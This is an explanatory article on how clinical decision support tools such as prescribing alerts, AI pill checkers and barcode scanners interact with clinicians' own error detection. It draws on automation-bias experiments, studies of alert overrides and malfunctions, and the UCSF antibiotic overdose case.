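# Clinical decision support as an independent check on clinicians or a substitute for their own error detection

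## What it means for decision support to be an independent check

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician warnings, advice or flagged findings about a particular patient. Doctors probably encounter it most often when they enter a prescription into the electronic record and get a warning that the drug interacts with one the patient already takes. Other tools mark suspicious areas on an X-ray, interpret heart tracings or comment on a draft treatment plan. The case for all of them rests partly on the idea that a second look will catch some of clinicians' mistakes.

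Whether decision support adds a second check depends on whether clinicians still look for errors themselves. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) raised this problem in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, after an experiment with medical students. They wrote that clinicians should make every effort to find errors on their own, so that the software works as an "independent check" and not as a "replacement" for their own error detection. They worried that an extra layer of defence can weaken the existing one or, at worst, replace it.

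An independent check is a second search for errors, made without knowing or relying on the result of the first. A tool is a substitute when its check replaces a human one. This can happen by design, when a hospital decides that no person will check, or by drift, when the procedure still requires a person to check but the person gradually stops. Drift is harder to notice because the staffing, the screen and the written procedure all stay the same.

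Psychologists call the habit behind the drift automation bias, the tendency to rely on a tool's output instead of looking for information and errors oneself. It can lead to an omission error, in which the clinician misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a doctor prescribes penicillin to an allergic patient because no alert appeared. It can also lead to a commission error, in which the clinician acts on a wrong warning or wrong advice. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, published in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, describes a nurse who noticed that the display on a drug-dispensing cabinet disagreed with the patient's medication record and trusted the display. The patient received diltiazem, a heart drug, instead of the epilepsy drug Dilantin, and by the next morning had dangerously low blood pressure and a slow pulse.

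### Four ways to arrange the work

In the prescribing example, the doctor chooses a drug, then the software compares the order with the patient's record and a list of known dangers. If it finds a problem, it shows an alert. In principle this is close to an independent check, since the doctor has already made a decision. But the doctor knows beforehand that the alerts are switched on. And if the software uses the same record that the doctor reads, neither can find an allergy that nobody wrote down.

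During a colonoscopy, the doctor moves a camera through the bowel while software draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp, so both can search at the same time. This amounts to two separate checks only if the doctor examines the whole image rather than just the boxes.

An electrocardiograph, the machine that records the heart's electrical activity, often prints its own interpretation on the tracing. The clinician who reviews the tracing is then the second check, and has seen the machine's answer before looking at the evidence. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the mistake led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

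Finally, the tool can work alone. A public defibrillator analyses the heart rhythm of a person who has collapsed and permits a shock only if a shock can treat that rhythm. No clinician reads the tracing first. Strictly speaking, this is no longer decision support, because there is no clinician to support, but the other arrangements can drift toward it. A doctor who has stopped checking for interactions because they expect the alerts to catch them is already relying almost entirely on the tool for that check, even if the hospital's procedure requires the doctor to check too.

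### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose 1,000 prescriptions each contain one error. A clinician working alone misses 20% of the errors, a tool misses 10%, and the clinician acts on every correct warning. The tool leaves 100 errors unflagged. The clinician catches 80 of those, so 20 get through, a combined miss rate of 2%.

That figure comes from multiplying 20% by 10%, which is valid only if the clinician also misses 20% of the 100 errors that the tool missed. The two checks are then independent in the statistical sense, meaning that knowing one failed doesn't change the probability that the other did.

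A clinician and a tool that work separately may still miss many of the same errors, because some errors are harder for anyone to see. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 errors are hard and 800 are easy. The clinician misses 120 hard errors and 80 easy ones, or 20% overall. The tool misses 80 hard errors and 20 easy ones, or 10% overall. If their failures are unrelated within each group, both will miss 48 hard errors and 2 easy ones. These 50 shared errors make the combined miss rate 5%, two and a half times the 2% found by multiplying the overall rates, even though the clinician has not become less careful and neither check has influenced the other.

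Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. Engineers had applied two-version designs to aircraft flaps and railway signals and proposed them for nuclear reactor shutdown. The expected gain in reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

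Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million more cases and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

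Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the million tests. But at least two programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened about 126 times. On two tests, eight programs failed.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which holds in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Similar teaching doesn't seem to explain this, since the common faults turned up in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to make similar mistakes. When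 they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, their answers were surprisingly similar.

Knight and Leveson tested one small application, and they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it doesn't work. Some advocates of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The tenfold excess can't be used as a multiplier in medicine, because it counts coincident failures among any of 27 programs, not between one clinician and one tool.

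In medicine, too, separate work does not guarantee separate errors. A doctor and a piece of software differ far more than two students writing Pascal, so their errors may well overlap less. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) consider a smaller overlap plausible but not guaranteed, and note that breast lesions that radiologists find difficult tend to be difficult for AI too. They want hospitals to measure the overlap.

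### What happens when the clinician expects a second check

Knight and Leveson's programs had no access to each other's answers, but clinicians know that the tool is there and search less because of it. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a further analysis of the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, measured how long the students spent in a drug reference while prescribing. They spent 34% of their time on the task there without alerts, 18.2% with correct alerts and 26.6% with incorrect alerts. Some of the drop with correct alerts may have been a sensible way to save time. But the students could only find out which kind of alerts they had by verification, meaning a comparison of the tool's output with another source, and they did less of it with both kinds.

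A short formula keeps track of all this:

missed errors = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here *s* is the share of errors that the tool flags, *a* is the chance that the clinician overrides a correct flag, and *b* is the chance that the clinician misses an error that the tool did not flag. The left-hand term represents errors that the tool flagged but the clinician let through, and the right-hand term represents errors that neither caught.

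With the tool from the example, which flags 90% of errors, the formula gives these results:

| Situation | a | b | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks, every correct flag heeded | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Some errors are hard for both | 0% | 50% | 5% |
| The clinician no longer looks for unflagged errors | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Independent checks, one correct flag in ten overridden | 10% | 20% | 11% |
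| One correct flag in ten overridden, no search for unflagged errors | 10% | 100% | 19% |

Dependence raises *b*, the share of unflagged errors that the clinician also misses. The formula gives the same result whether *b* rises because the unflagged errors are the hard ones or because the clinician has stopped looking. At full dependence *b* reaches 100%, which means the clinician detects no errors beyond those the tool flags. If the clinician heeds every correct flag, the combined miss rate is then the tool's own miss rate of 10%.

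It would be a mistake to read this as an argument against the tool. A 10% miss rate is five times worse than the 2% that two independent checks would deliver, but it is still half of what the clinician misses alone. Full reliance does harm only when the tool is worse than the person who relies on it. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, *a* was 8.3%, and the students missed 77.8% of errors when the alert was absent, against 49.1% when they had no tool at all. If those values held steady, a tool would need to flag only about 41% of errors to leave fewer missed than no tool would. (They might not hold steady, and experienced doctors would have different ones.)

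The override term deserves more attention than it usually gets. In the table, a clinician who searches diligently but overrides one correct flag in ten misses slightly more errors than one who never searches and obeys every flag. Vigilance can mean searching for errors oneself or distrusting the tool, and only the first is worth having for its own sake. However, the formula counts only missed errors. A clinician who accepts every correct warning without verification will also accept every false one, and the formula leaves out the commission errors that result.

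Better software helps, but some of the benefit is lost. Lyell and colleagues point out that people rely more on highly accurate automation, which leaves them less able to notice when it fails. In the formula, a higher *s* brings a higher *b*. The improvement is usually still worthwhile. A tool that goes from flagging 90% of errors to 95% halves the number left unflagged, so *b* would have to more than double before the clinician and the tool together missed more errors than before.

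### Why people lean on the tool

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviews research on over-reliance, with a focus on health care. It found that most studies show better overall performance with decision support, but that researchers often fail to recognise the new errors it introduces. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), pools four health-care studies that compared people who received wrong computer output with people who received none. Three tested how well participants read electrocardiograms, and one tested whether health professionals could spot errors in drug infusions. Participants made the wrong decision on 231 of 427 occasions (54%) with the wrong output and on 172 of 407 (42%) without it, a 26% increase in risk (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

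The 42% matters as much as the increase because much of what looks like people following a tool's wrong advice is error they would have made anyway. A better measure counts only the cases in which someone had the right answer, consulted the tool and switched to a wrong one. Goddard found four studies that reported this, with rates between 6% and 11% of cases. In Friedman's 1999 study, clinicians switched to a wrong diagnosis in 6% of cases and to a right one in 12%, so they had more correct diagnoses after consulting the tool. However, none of the four studies controlled for the effect.

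Among the causes, Goddard most emphasises the trade-off between trust in the tool and confidence in oneself. People follow a tool when they trust it more than their own judgement, which becomes a problem when their trust doesn't match the tool's reliability. Inexperience at the task tends to increase reliance, probably because it lowers confidence. Experience with the tool may teach users where it fails, or make them so used to it that they stop monitoring it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the concern that the fluent, assured prose of language models will inspire more confidence than it deserves, but finds no study that tested this directly.

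In *ISMP Canada Automation Bias and Automation Complacency* (2016), Patient Safety Solutions reports three causes of automation bias and complacency identified by ISMP Canada, a medication-safety organisation: people choose the path of least mental effort, they believe that machines analyse better than humans do, and they shed responsibility when an automated system is doing the job.

The role of workload is less settled. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies, only six of them from health care, and found automation bias even when people had a single task. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had long held that it arises only when people juggle several. The bias in single tasks typically appeared when people had to make a diagnosis rather than monitor a process, and when the tool's answer was laborious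 to verify. Lyell and Coiera concluded that the bias appears to be associated with the mental load of making a decision, so remedies might aim to reduce that load. But *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* reports that students in the prescribing experiment who made omission errors had experienced lower mental load than those who did not. Perhaps both are right, and people hand work over because it is demanding and then feel less strain. The evidence isn't good enough to tell. Lyell and Coiera complain that few of their 40 studies tested the bias statistically against a control condition.

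Remedies for the bias have had mixed results. Goddard lists design changes that helped in individual studies, such as showing a confidence level for each piece of advice or giving information instead of commands. Training reduced the bias in some experiments but not in others. Making people accountable for their decisions reduced it in two studies, but in another what mattered was whether they already felt accountable.

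According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians reportedly defer most when a machine advises that a case is normal, which is the situation that *b* describes. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites work that found this tendency to defer particularly pronounced in ambiguous or rare cases and under time pressure. Ambiguous cases are also the ones that a clinician and a tool are most likely to get wrong even when working separately. If clinicians also search least in those cases, both sources of dependence, shared difficulty and deference, affect the same patients, and an average miss rate will hide this.

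## Prescribing alerts that are right, wrong or missing

A prescribing alert can be correct, be false, or fail to appear when it should. Lyell and colleagues tested the same people in all three situations and with the alerts switched off. The results can be used to estimate how good the alerts must be before people miss fewer errors with them than without them. The participants were 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree, who would soon be prescribing as junior doctors.

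### How the experiment worked

Each student worked through nine scenarios on a simulated prescribing system. Each scenario had a short patient history and a list of three or eight medicines to prescribe. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient, for example because the dose was too high or it interacted with another drug. The student was supposed to notice this and leave it out. The other medicines were safe. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

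In three scenarios, the alerts worked properly. A warning appeared when the student entered the dangerous prescription, and the student had to remove the drug or type a reason for overriding the warning. In another three, the system gave no warning for the dangerous drug and a false warning for a safe one. In the remaining three, the alerts were off, and the students knew it.

The students could open a standard drug reference, the Australian Medicines Handbook, at any time, including from the alert. Lyell and colleagues told them that the alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect", and that they should always double-check against the reference and believe it if the two disagreed. This description overstated the alerts' accuracy, since they were wrong in half of the scenarios in which they were on.

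### What the alerts did to the error rate

| Alerts | Dangerous drug prescribed (omission error) | Safe drug withheld (commission error) |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

With no alerts (top row), the students missed about half of the errors, even though they knew that no software was checking their work and could find the answer with one click. Correct alerts prevented most of these misses. But when the software failed to flag an error, the students did much worse than with no alerts at all. In nearly two-thirds of cases with a false alert, they withheld a drug that the patient needed.

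The paper's percentages are easy to misread because some are differences in percentage points and others are relative changes. The "28.7% more" omission errors it reports with incorrect alerts is a rise of 28.7 percentage points, from 49.1% to 77.8%, which is a relative increase of about 58%. The paper also reports 58.8% fewer total errors with correct alerts and 86.6% more with incorrect ones. These are relative changes in the number of mistakes of every kind, including copying slips. There were 320 mistakes with the alerts off, 132 with correct alerts and 597 with incorrect ones. *ChatGPT in Medical Education*, a 2024 article, wrongly gives 86.6% and 58.8% as the error rates themselves.

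Most of the increase from 320 to 597 errors came from false alerts. Compared with when the alerts were off, the students withheld 205 more safe drugs, prescribed 118 more dangerous ones and made 46 fewer errors of other kinds. The increase per scenario is a little smaller than 86.6%, because the counts cover somewhat more scenarios with incorrect alerts than with no alerts. This is because Lyell and colleagues left out scenarios in which a planned interruption never happened.

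The students overrode 8.3% of the correct alerts, often because the patient already took the drug or because the condition needed treatment. Some gave the same reasons for overriding false alerts, although there they more often cited the drug reference. They apparently had trouble recognising both correct and false alerts.

### How many errors a tool must flag

With the students' values for *a* (8.3%) and *b* (77.8%), the formula for missed errors becomes:

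missed errors = s × 8.3% + (1 − s) × 77.8%

The tool breaks even when this equals the 49.1% that the students missed alone:

s = (77.8 − 49.1) / (77.8 − 8.3) = 0.41

Above that 41% threshold the tool reduces omissions, but by less than it would if the students stayed as watchful as they were without alerts. The table shows the difference by comparing them with hypothetical students who miss only 49.1% of unflagged errors, the real students' rate without alerts.

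| Errors flagged | Missed, with the observed reliance | Missed, if users stayed as watchful as without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 36% | 25% |
| 80% | 22% | 16% |
| 95% | 12% | 10% |

Real systems probably belong somewhere in the middle of the table. The *Factsheet* (2024) from Leapfrog Group, an organisation that rates hospitals, describes a test in which American hospitals enter orders for made-up patients to see whether their systems raise an alert. To meet the group's standard, a system must flag at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors. Becker's Hospital Review's *CPOE systems prevent some medication errors, but miss nearly 40%* summarises results from 2015, when systems failed to flag about 39% of potentially harmful orders and 13% of potentially fatal ones. If users behaved like the students, a system at the 60% threshold would be well worth having,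 but they would miss 11 more errors in every hundred because they relied on it.

The calculation assumes that *b* stays at 77.8% however accurate the tool is. It may rise as tools become more accurate, but it cannot exceed 100%, which would mean that the students caught none of the unflagged errors. In that case, the break-even point would rise only to about 56%, and a tool that flagged 80% of errors would leave 27% of all errors undetected, still far below 49.1%.

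A more awkward assumption is that the false alerts did not affect how students handled the missing ones. In the experiment a missing alert always came with a false one, so the effect of a missing alert alone is unknown. Students who had just removed the falsely flagged drug may have thought they had finished, in which case 77.8% is too high. Or some may have recognised the false alert, become suspicious and checked everything else, in which case it is too low. The design also means that the calculation leaves out the harm from false alerts themselves. A tool that flags 80% of errors but constantly raises false alarms could still harm patients by keeping them off drugs they need.

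The values also come from students, and an experienced doctor would presumably miss fewer than half of such errors unaided. The students had no real patients, time limit or competing work, and most had never trained on a prescribing system. Every scenario contained an error, whereas most prescriptions on a ward are correct, which gives doctors less reason to keep looking. The experiment shows that alerts can replace a person's own checking, but Lyell and colleagues say it cannot establish how often this happens in clinics or how large the effect is there.

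### Why less checking went with more errors

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* examined the log of which drug reference entries the students opened and for how long. Students spent a smaller share of their time in the reference when they had alerts. Fewer students opened the entry for the dangerous drug when its alert was missing than when alerts were off, and those who skipped the entry were more likely to miss the error. Students who did not look up a falsely flagged drug were more likely to withhold it.

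Students often missed the error even after opening the entry that would have revealed it. This happened to 35% of students with the alerts off and 46% with incorrect alerts. Among those who opened the entry that contradicted a false alert, 45.9% followed the alert anyway. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". One explanation is that people who trust a tool put less effort into processing what they read, even when they perform a check.

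The time measurements fit that account, though the differences are modest. Students who made omission errors spent 24.7% of their task time in the reference, compared with 28.4% for those who did not. For commission errors after false alerts, the figures were 23.6% and 29.7%. These averages exclude every scenario in which the student opened no reference, and a software fault lost the timings for many others. According to the 2019 analysis, less reading very likely caused more errors. That is plausible, since the reference contained the answer, but reading time was not randomly assigned, and careful students may both read more and notice more for other reasons.

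By 2017 researchers had tried to make people check automated advice by training them about automation bias, prompting them to verify, and letting them experience the automation's failures beforehand, but Lyell and colleagues reported that these measures had achieved little. Their own experiment suggests why. The students had been told that the alerts could be wrong, had watched a demonstration of the reference and had been instructed to use it every time. Without a comparison group that received no such instructions, it is impossible to know how much worse they would have done. People who have been given a general warning still don't know which alert is wrong, and those prompted to open a reference page may not read it properly. Checking everything also uses up the time that the tool was meant to save. Even the 2019 analysis calls it impractical to verify every prescription, and recommends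 that clinicians do so when a drug or problem is unfamiliar or when they suspect that something is wrong.

### Newer tests with pharmacists and doctors

A different approach is to show users how sure the tool is. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, tested this with 30 licensed American pharmacists. The pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference photograph, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each did this 100 times alone and 100 times with an AI system. Half the pharmacists saw a plain version, which marked whether the pills matched in colour, shape and other features. The rest also saw a chart of 50 predictions that showed how confident the system was.

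The pharmacists accepted 18.8% of wrongly filled bottles when working alone. When the AI correctly rejected such a bottle, they accepted it 8.2% of the time with the plain version and 3.9% with the confidence chart. When the AI wrongly approved it, they accepted it 23.3% of the time with the plain version and 16.7% with the chart. This second comparison is weak evidence that the chart protects against the AI's errors, because it rests on seven mistakes versus five. The AI approved only two of the 24 wrongly filled bottles, and 15 pharmacists in each group judged those two.

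The more important finding may be that the pharmacists' own detection suffered so little. With the plain version, a wrong approval raised their miss rate from 18.8% to 23.3%, while a missing alert raised the students' from 49.1% to 77.8%. Using the pharmacists' figures, the formula estimates that they would miss about 9% of wrong bottles with the plain version and 5% with the chart, compared with 19% without the AI. The comparison is rough because the pharmacists saw different photographs when they worked without the AI.

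Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, offer a clue to why. They tracked pharmacists' eyes by webcam during the same task. The pharmacists directed 19% to 26% of their glances at the AI's output, but they looked at the photograph of the pills as often as they did without the AI. When the advice was unhelpful, they spent longer on the original photographs. The students had to leave the prescription, open a drug entry and search it for a problem. Lyell and Coiera's review linked automation bias to tools whose answers are laborious to verify, and the pharmacists could verify theirs at a glance. The pharmacists' expertise may also explain the difference, and the eye tracking doesn't prove that they examined the photographs they looked at.

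Pharmacists who saw the confidence chart rejected 5.9% of correctly filled bottles that the AI had approved, compared with 0.8% for those who saw the plain version. Lester and colleagues consider extra checks an acceptable trade-off for catching wrong drugs. However, about a quarter of the bottles in their experiment were wrong. Suppose instead that 15 of every 1,000 are wrong and that the AI judges nearly all of them correctly. At the experiment's rates, the chart would cause about 50 more needless rejections per 1,000 bottles and catch less than one more wrong bottle. That might still be worthwhile if a second look takes a few seconds.

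Designers can also withhold the tool's advice until the user has decided, which preserves an independent first check. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) had 50 pharmacists work with advice that was visible from the start and with advice that appeared only if the AI disagreed with their decision. Pharmacists lost more trust in the AI when wrong advice appeared after they had made a correct decision than when it was visible from the start, but the average difference was only about two points on a 100-point scale. The study measured trust, so it does not show which arrangement catches more errors.

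Scepticism about AI does not seem to protect prescribers from its errors either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, published in July 2026, practising physicians decided how many doses of a drug to give simulated patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it. Most gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them. Neither a physician's attitude to AI nor their view of the system's reliability made a detectable difference.

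### When clinicians dismiss the alerts

In hospitals, the more common complaint is that doctors ignore alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) counted 7,098 drug-interaction alerts at one hospital and found that doctors overrode 92% of them. Earlier studies it cites found rates between 58% and 96%. These rates seem hard to reconcile with the behavior of students who overrode 8.3% of correct alerts and followed most of the false ones.

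Much of the difference comes from the alerts. Every correct alert in the experiment concerned a drug that the patient should not have had, so every override was an error. Hospital systems warn about many drug combinations that are unlikely to hurt the particular patient, so overriding those warnings is often right. If five of 100 alerts matter and a doctor overrides 92, the override rate is 92% whether the doctor heeded all five or none. In the formula, *a* is the share of those five that the doctor dismissed, which almost no override statistic measures.

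If a tool flags 80% of errors and users miss 77.8% of the rest, users who override more than about 42% of the correct alerts will miss more errors than they would without the tool. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (January 2026) describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also override warnings that could prevent harm.

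Better-targeted alerts seem to get more attention. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (October 2025) covers a warning that appears only for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 such alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken this kind of painkiller before and about 4% when the patient had not. Some of the students had reasoned the same way, overriding correct alerts because the patient already took the drug. Past use is some evidence that a patient tolerates a drug, but it doesn't rule out harm that builds up slowly.

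Override rates are not always high. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* (2023) examined 46,212 medication alerts in Saudi Arabia and found that physicians overrode 22% to 29% of them, depending on where in the hospital they worked.

Doctors who dismiss most alerts may still depend on them, because dismissing a warning and assuming that no warning means no danger both save effort. A doctor may click past 20 irrelevant interaction warnings in a morning and still assume that the system would have flagged a truly dangerous interaction. High override rates alone can't show whether this happens, because they record only what doctors do when an alert appears, not how carefully they check when none does.

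### When an alert silently stops working

An alert can also fail to appear because its rule is broken. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One involved amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that can damage the thyroid. The hospital's software was supposed to suggest a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule, which still checked for 40.

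Patients who already took amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the alert continued to appear for them. It failed only for new patients, who would not have triggered it during their first year anyway, so the number of alerts fell gradually as new patients replaced old ones. One of the investigators discovered the fault in February 2013, when the alert did not appear during a demonstration. Wright and colleagues estimate that 9,774 alerts had failed to appear by then.

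They then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts appeared over time, and noticed that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped appearing for 850 days. Someone had apparently edited the wrong rule and added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status without specifying any values, so no child could meet them. An estimated 176,708 alerts failed to appear, though one child could account for several. Massachusetts law requires lead testing. The reminders for one-, three- and four-year-olds worked normally throughout.

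A software upgrade caused the opposite problem. The system began to recommend mammograms and cervical smears for a healthy two-month-old boy, and users complained immediately.

These failures are worse than an average detection rate suggests. After a change of code, a tool that flags 80% of errors overall may flag none of a particular kind, for every patient at once, while its users keep relying on it. With the students' figures, the miss rate for that kind of error would rise from 8.3% to 77.8%, compared with 49.1% among people who know they have no tool. It is unknown whether anything like this happened in Boston, because Wright and colleagues counted missing alerts, not missing tests, and many doctors may have ordered the tests from memory.

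Other hospitals have similar problems. In a survey by Wright and colleagues, 27 of the 29 chief medical information officers who responded had experienced at least one malfunction. The sample was small and not representative, but *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later found the same patterns across organisations and record systems.

In the survey, 24 of the 29 officers said they had learned of malfunctions from users, and only six had ever found one by reviewing reports of how their alerts performed. Relying on users works for absurd alerts but is a poor way to find missing ones, because the doctors most likely to notice that the lead reminder has stopped are those who would have remembered the test anyway. Wright and colleagues recommend that hospitals monitor how often each alert appears and retest existing rules after every related change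 or major upgrade.

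## A hospital overdose that passed every check

The broken rules in Boston went unnoticed because no alert appeared. At a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital in 2013, the software did warn about a mistaken order, but a 16-year-old boy still swallowed about 39 times the correct dose of an antibiotic. After the warning, a pharmacist reviewed the order, a robot picked the tablets, and a nurse scanned them at the bedside.

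Most public information about the case comes from Robert Wachter, a senior UCSF doctor who interviewed the people involved and wrote about it in his book *The Digital Doctor*. He gives a step-by-step account in a 2015 Lean Blog interview, *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare*.

### From the order to the bedside

The boy came in for a routine colonoscopy. He regularly took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day, and the doctor intended to order the usual dose. But the ordering screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the doctor entered the dose as if it were in milligrams. With that setting, software multiplies the number by the patient's weight, so an overdose of about 39 times suggests that the doctor typed the correct total dose for a boy who weighed about 39 kilograms. The same slip with a four-kilogram baby would produce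 only a fourfold overdose, which is much harder to spot than 39 tablets. *A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013), a patient-safety commentary from the same year, discusses weight-based dosing errors in children and the risk that computerised ordering will make staff complacent.

The software warned the doctor that this was an overdose, and the doctor dismissed the alert. Colleagues had advised the doctor to ignore the alerts, according to *Alert Fatigue* on PSNet, the US government's patient-safety website. The pharmacist also received an alert and dismissed it. Wachter, in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, puts the number of alerts at UCSF at 30,000 a month for doctors and 160,000 for pharmacists. The pharmacists' alerts average nearly four a minute, day and night. The pharmacist was handling them in a cramped room with three colleagues.

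The number of alerts doesn't fully explain the pharmacist's decision. Lean Blog's interviewer, who had read the book, recalls that the pharmacist knew the doctor was good and assumed the dose was part of a new research protocol. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) reports that Wachter also explained the error by saying that staff saw that the numbers were right but missed that the unit was wrong. The medical students who opened the correct drug entry but still prescribed the dangerous drug made a similar mistake.

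The order then went to a $7 million robot, which picked out the tablets. A nurse who had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering an unfamiliar ward received them sealed and barcoded. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the dose seemed like a lot to her and that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. Wachter adds that she didn't want to look foolish and didn't feel she had permission to stop the process. She asked the boy, who didn't know.

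She also had what seemed a good reason to carry on, because a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order and she believed the barcode scanner would show for certain whether it was right. She scanned the first tablet, and the scanner showed that 38 more were needed. Like the pharmacist, she wondered whether research explained the dose. The tablets filled half a cup, and the boy swallowed them all.

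Staff discovered the error only when he complained of anxiety, tingling and numbness. He had a major seizure and spent about an extra week in intensive care. He survived, and the hospital did not fire anyone.

### Why the later checks added so little

| Check | Errors it could catch | What it left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to the doctor | A dose above the safe limit | Whether the doctor took the warning seriously |
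| Pharmacist's review, with a second alert | A wrong drug, dose or unit | The unit, because the pharmacist trusted the doctor |
| Dispensing robot | A wrong count or the wrong drug from the shelf | Whether the order was right |
| Nurse's own judgement | A dose that looked wrong | The order, once the scanner had confirmed it |
| Barcode scan | Tablets that did not match the order | Whether the order was right |

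Two alerts flagged the dose, and each time a person decided to keep it. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* describes the safeguards in general this way, but the robot and the scanner gave no warning, because they could only follow the order or compare the tablets with it. Wachter told Lean Blog that he hadn't realised until he analysed the case that the barcode's job at that stage is "to defend the order".

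Almost all of the nurse's reassurance about the dose came from one mistaken entry. She thought a doctor, a pharmacist and a scanner had each confirmed the dose, but the pharmacist had relied partly on the doctor's reputation, and the scanner had only reproduced the doctor's order.

A hospital can lose much of its protection against wrong orders while the number of checks it lists stays the same. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each order goes through five checks, and each check independently misses 20% of wrong orders. One wrong order in 3,125 would reach a patient. If two of the five are a robot and a scanner that cannot detect a wrong order, only three checks remain and one in 125 gets through. If the pharmacist and the nurse also relax because someone has checked before them, and each now misses 60%, about one in 14 gets through.

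The scan may even have made things worse. The nurse had a doubt before she scanned the tablet, and the scan seemed to settle it. A check that can't detect a particular kind of error can make that error more likely to get through if people believe the check would catch it. No one can know whether she would have called someone without the scanner, but she told Wachter that the system around her kept signaling that the dose was right.

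The nurse who gave diltiazem instead of Dilantin was misled in much the same way. A member of the pharmacy staff had accepted the wrong drug in the ordering system, and the dispensing cabinet then displayed it, so the mistake looked to the nurse like independent information from a machine. PSQH points out that users tend to forget that a device's information may depend on what a person entered.

Wachter proposes reviewing the ignored alerts one by one and removing those that people click past every time. That would make the remaining alerts more noticeable, but a hospital that removed its overdose alerts for that reason would have lost the only safeguard that correctly identified this error. Ranking alerts by severity seems safer. A doctor quoted by The Hospitalist notes that aircraft often do this but the typical patient-record system does not.

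A hospital could also make the scanner compare the dose with a safe maximum for the patient. This would largely repeat the check that triggered the alerts the doctor and pharmacist dismissed, but the warning would reach someone who had the tablets in front of her and already suspected a problem.

### Errors that the same layers stop

Wachter believes that the robot removed a human check that nobody had listed as a check. Before the robot, a pharmacy technician would have poured the tablets from a jar and, he thinks, stopped about halfway to ask the pharmacist what was going on. KQED's *Robots Are Now Handling Pills*, about UCSF's robotic pharmacy, argues that robots count pills more accurately than people. Both claims could be true, because a robot may make fewer counting errors than a technician and still be unable to recognise that a correct count is absurd.

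However, people don't always notice absurd quantities either. PSNet describes a correct order for 800 mg of phenytoin (Dilantin), which required four vials. The nurse misread it as 8,000 mg, took 32 vials from three dispensing machines, and gave the dose using two drip bags and an additional line. The patient died several minutes after the infusion. No scanner had confirmed that 32 vials was right, but the nurse still didn't notice the error while handling them all. A technician at UCSF might well have questioned 39 tablets, but that is far from certain.

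In the phenytoin case, a scanner that counted vials against the order, as UCSF's scanner counted tablets, should have flagged the fifth vial. Robots and scanners protect against errors made after the order, such as a misread dose or the wrong drug from the shelf, but at UCSF the error was in the order itself.

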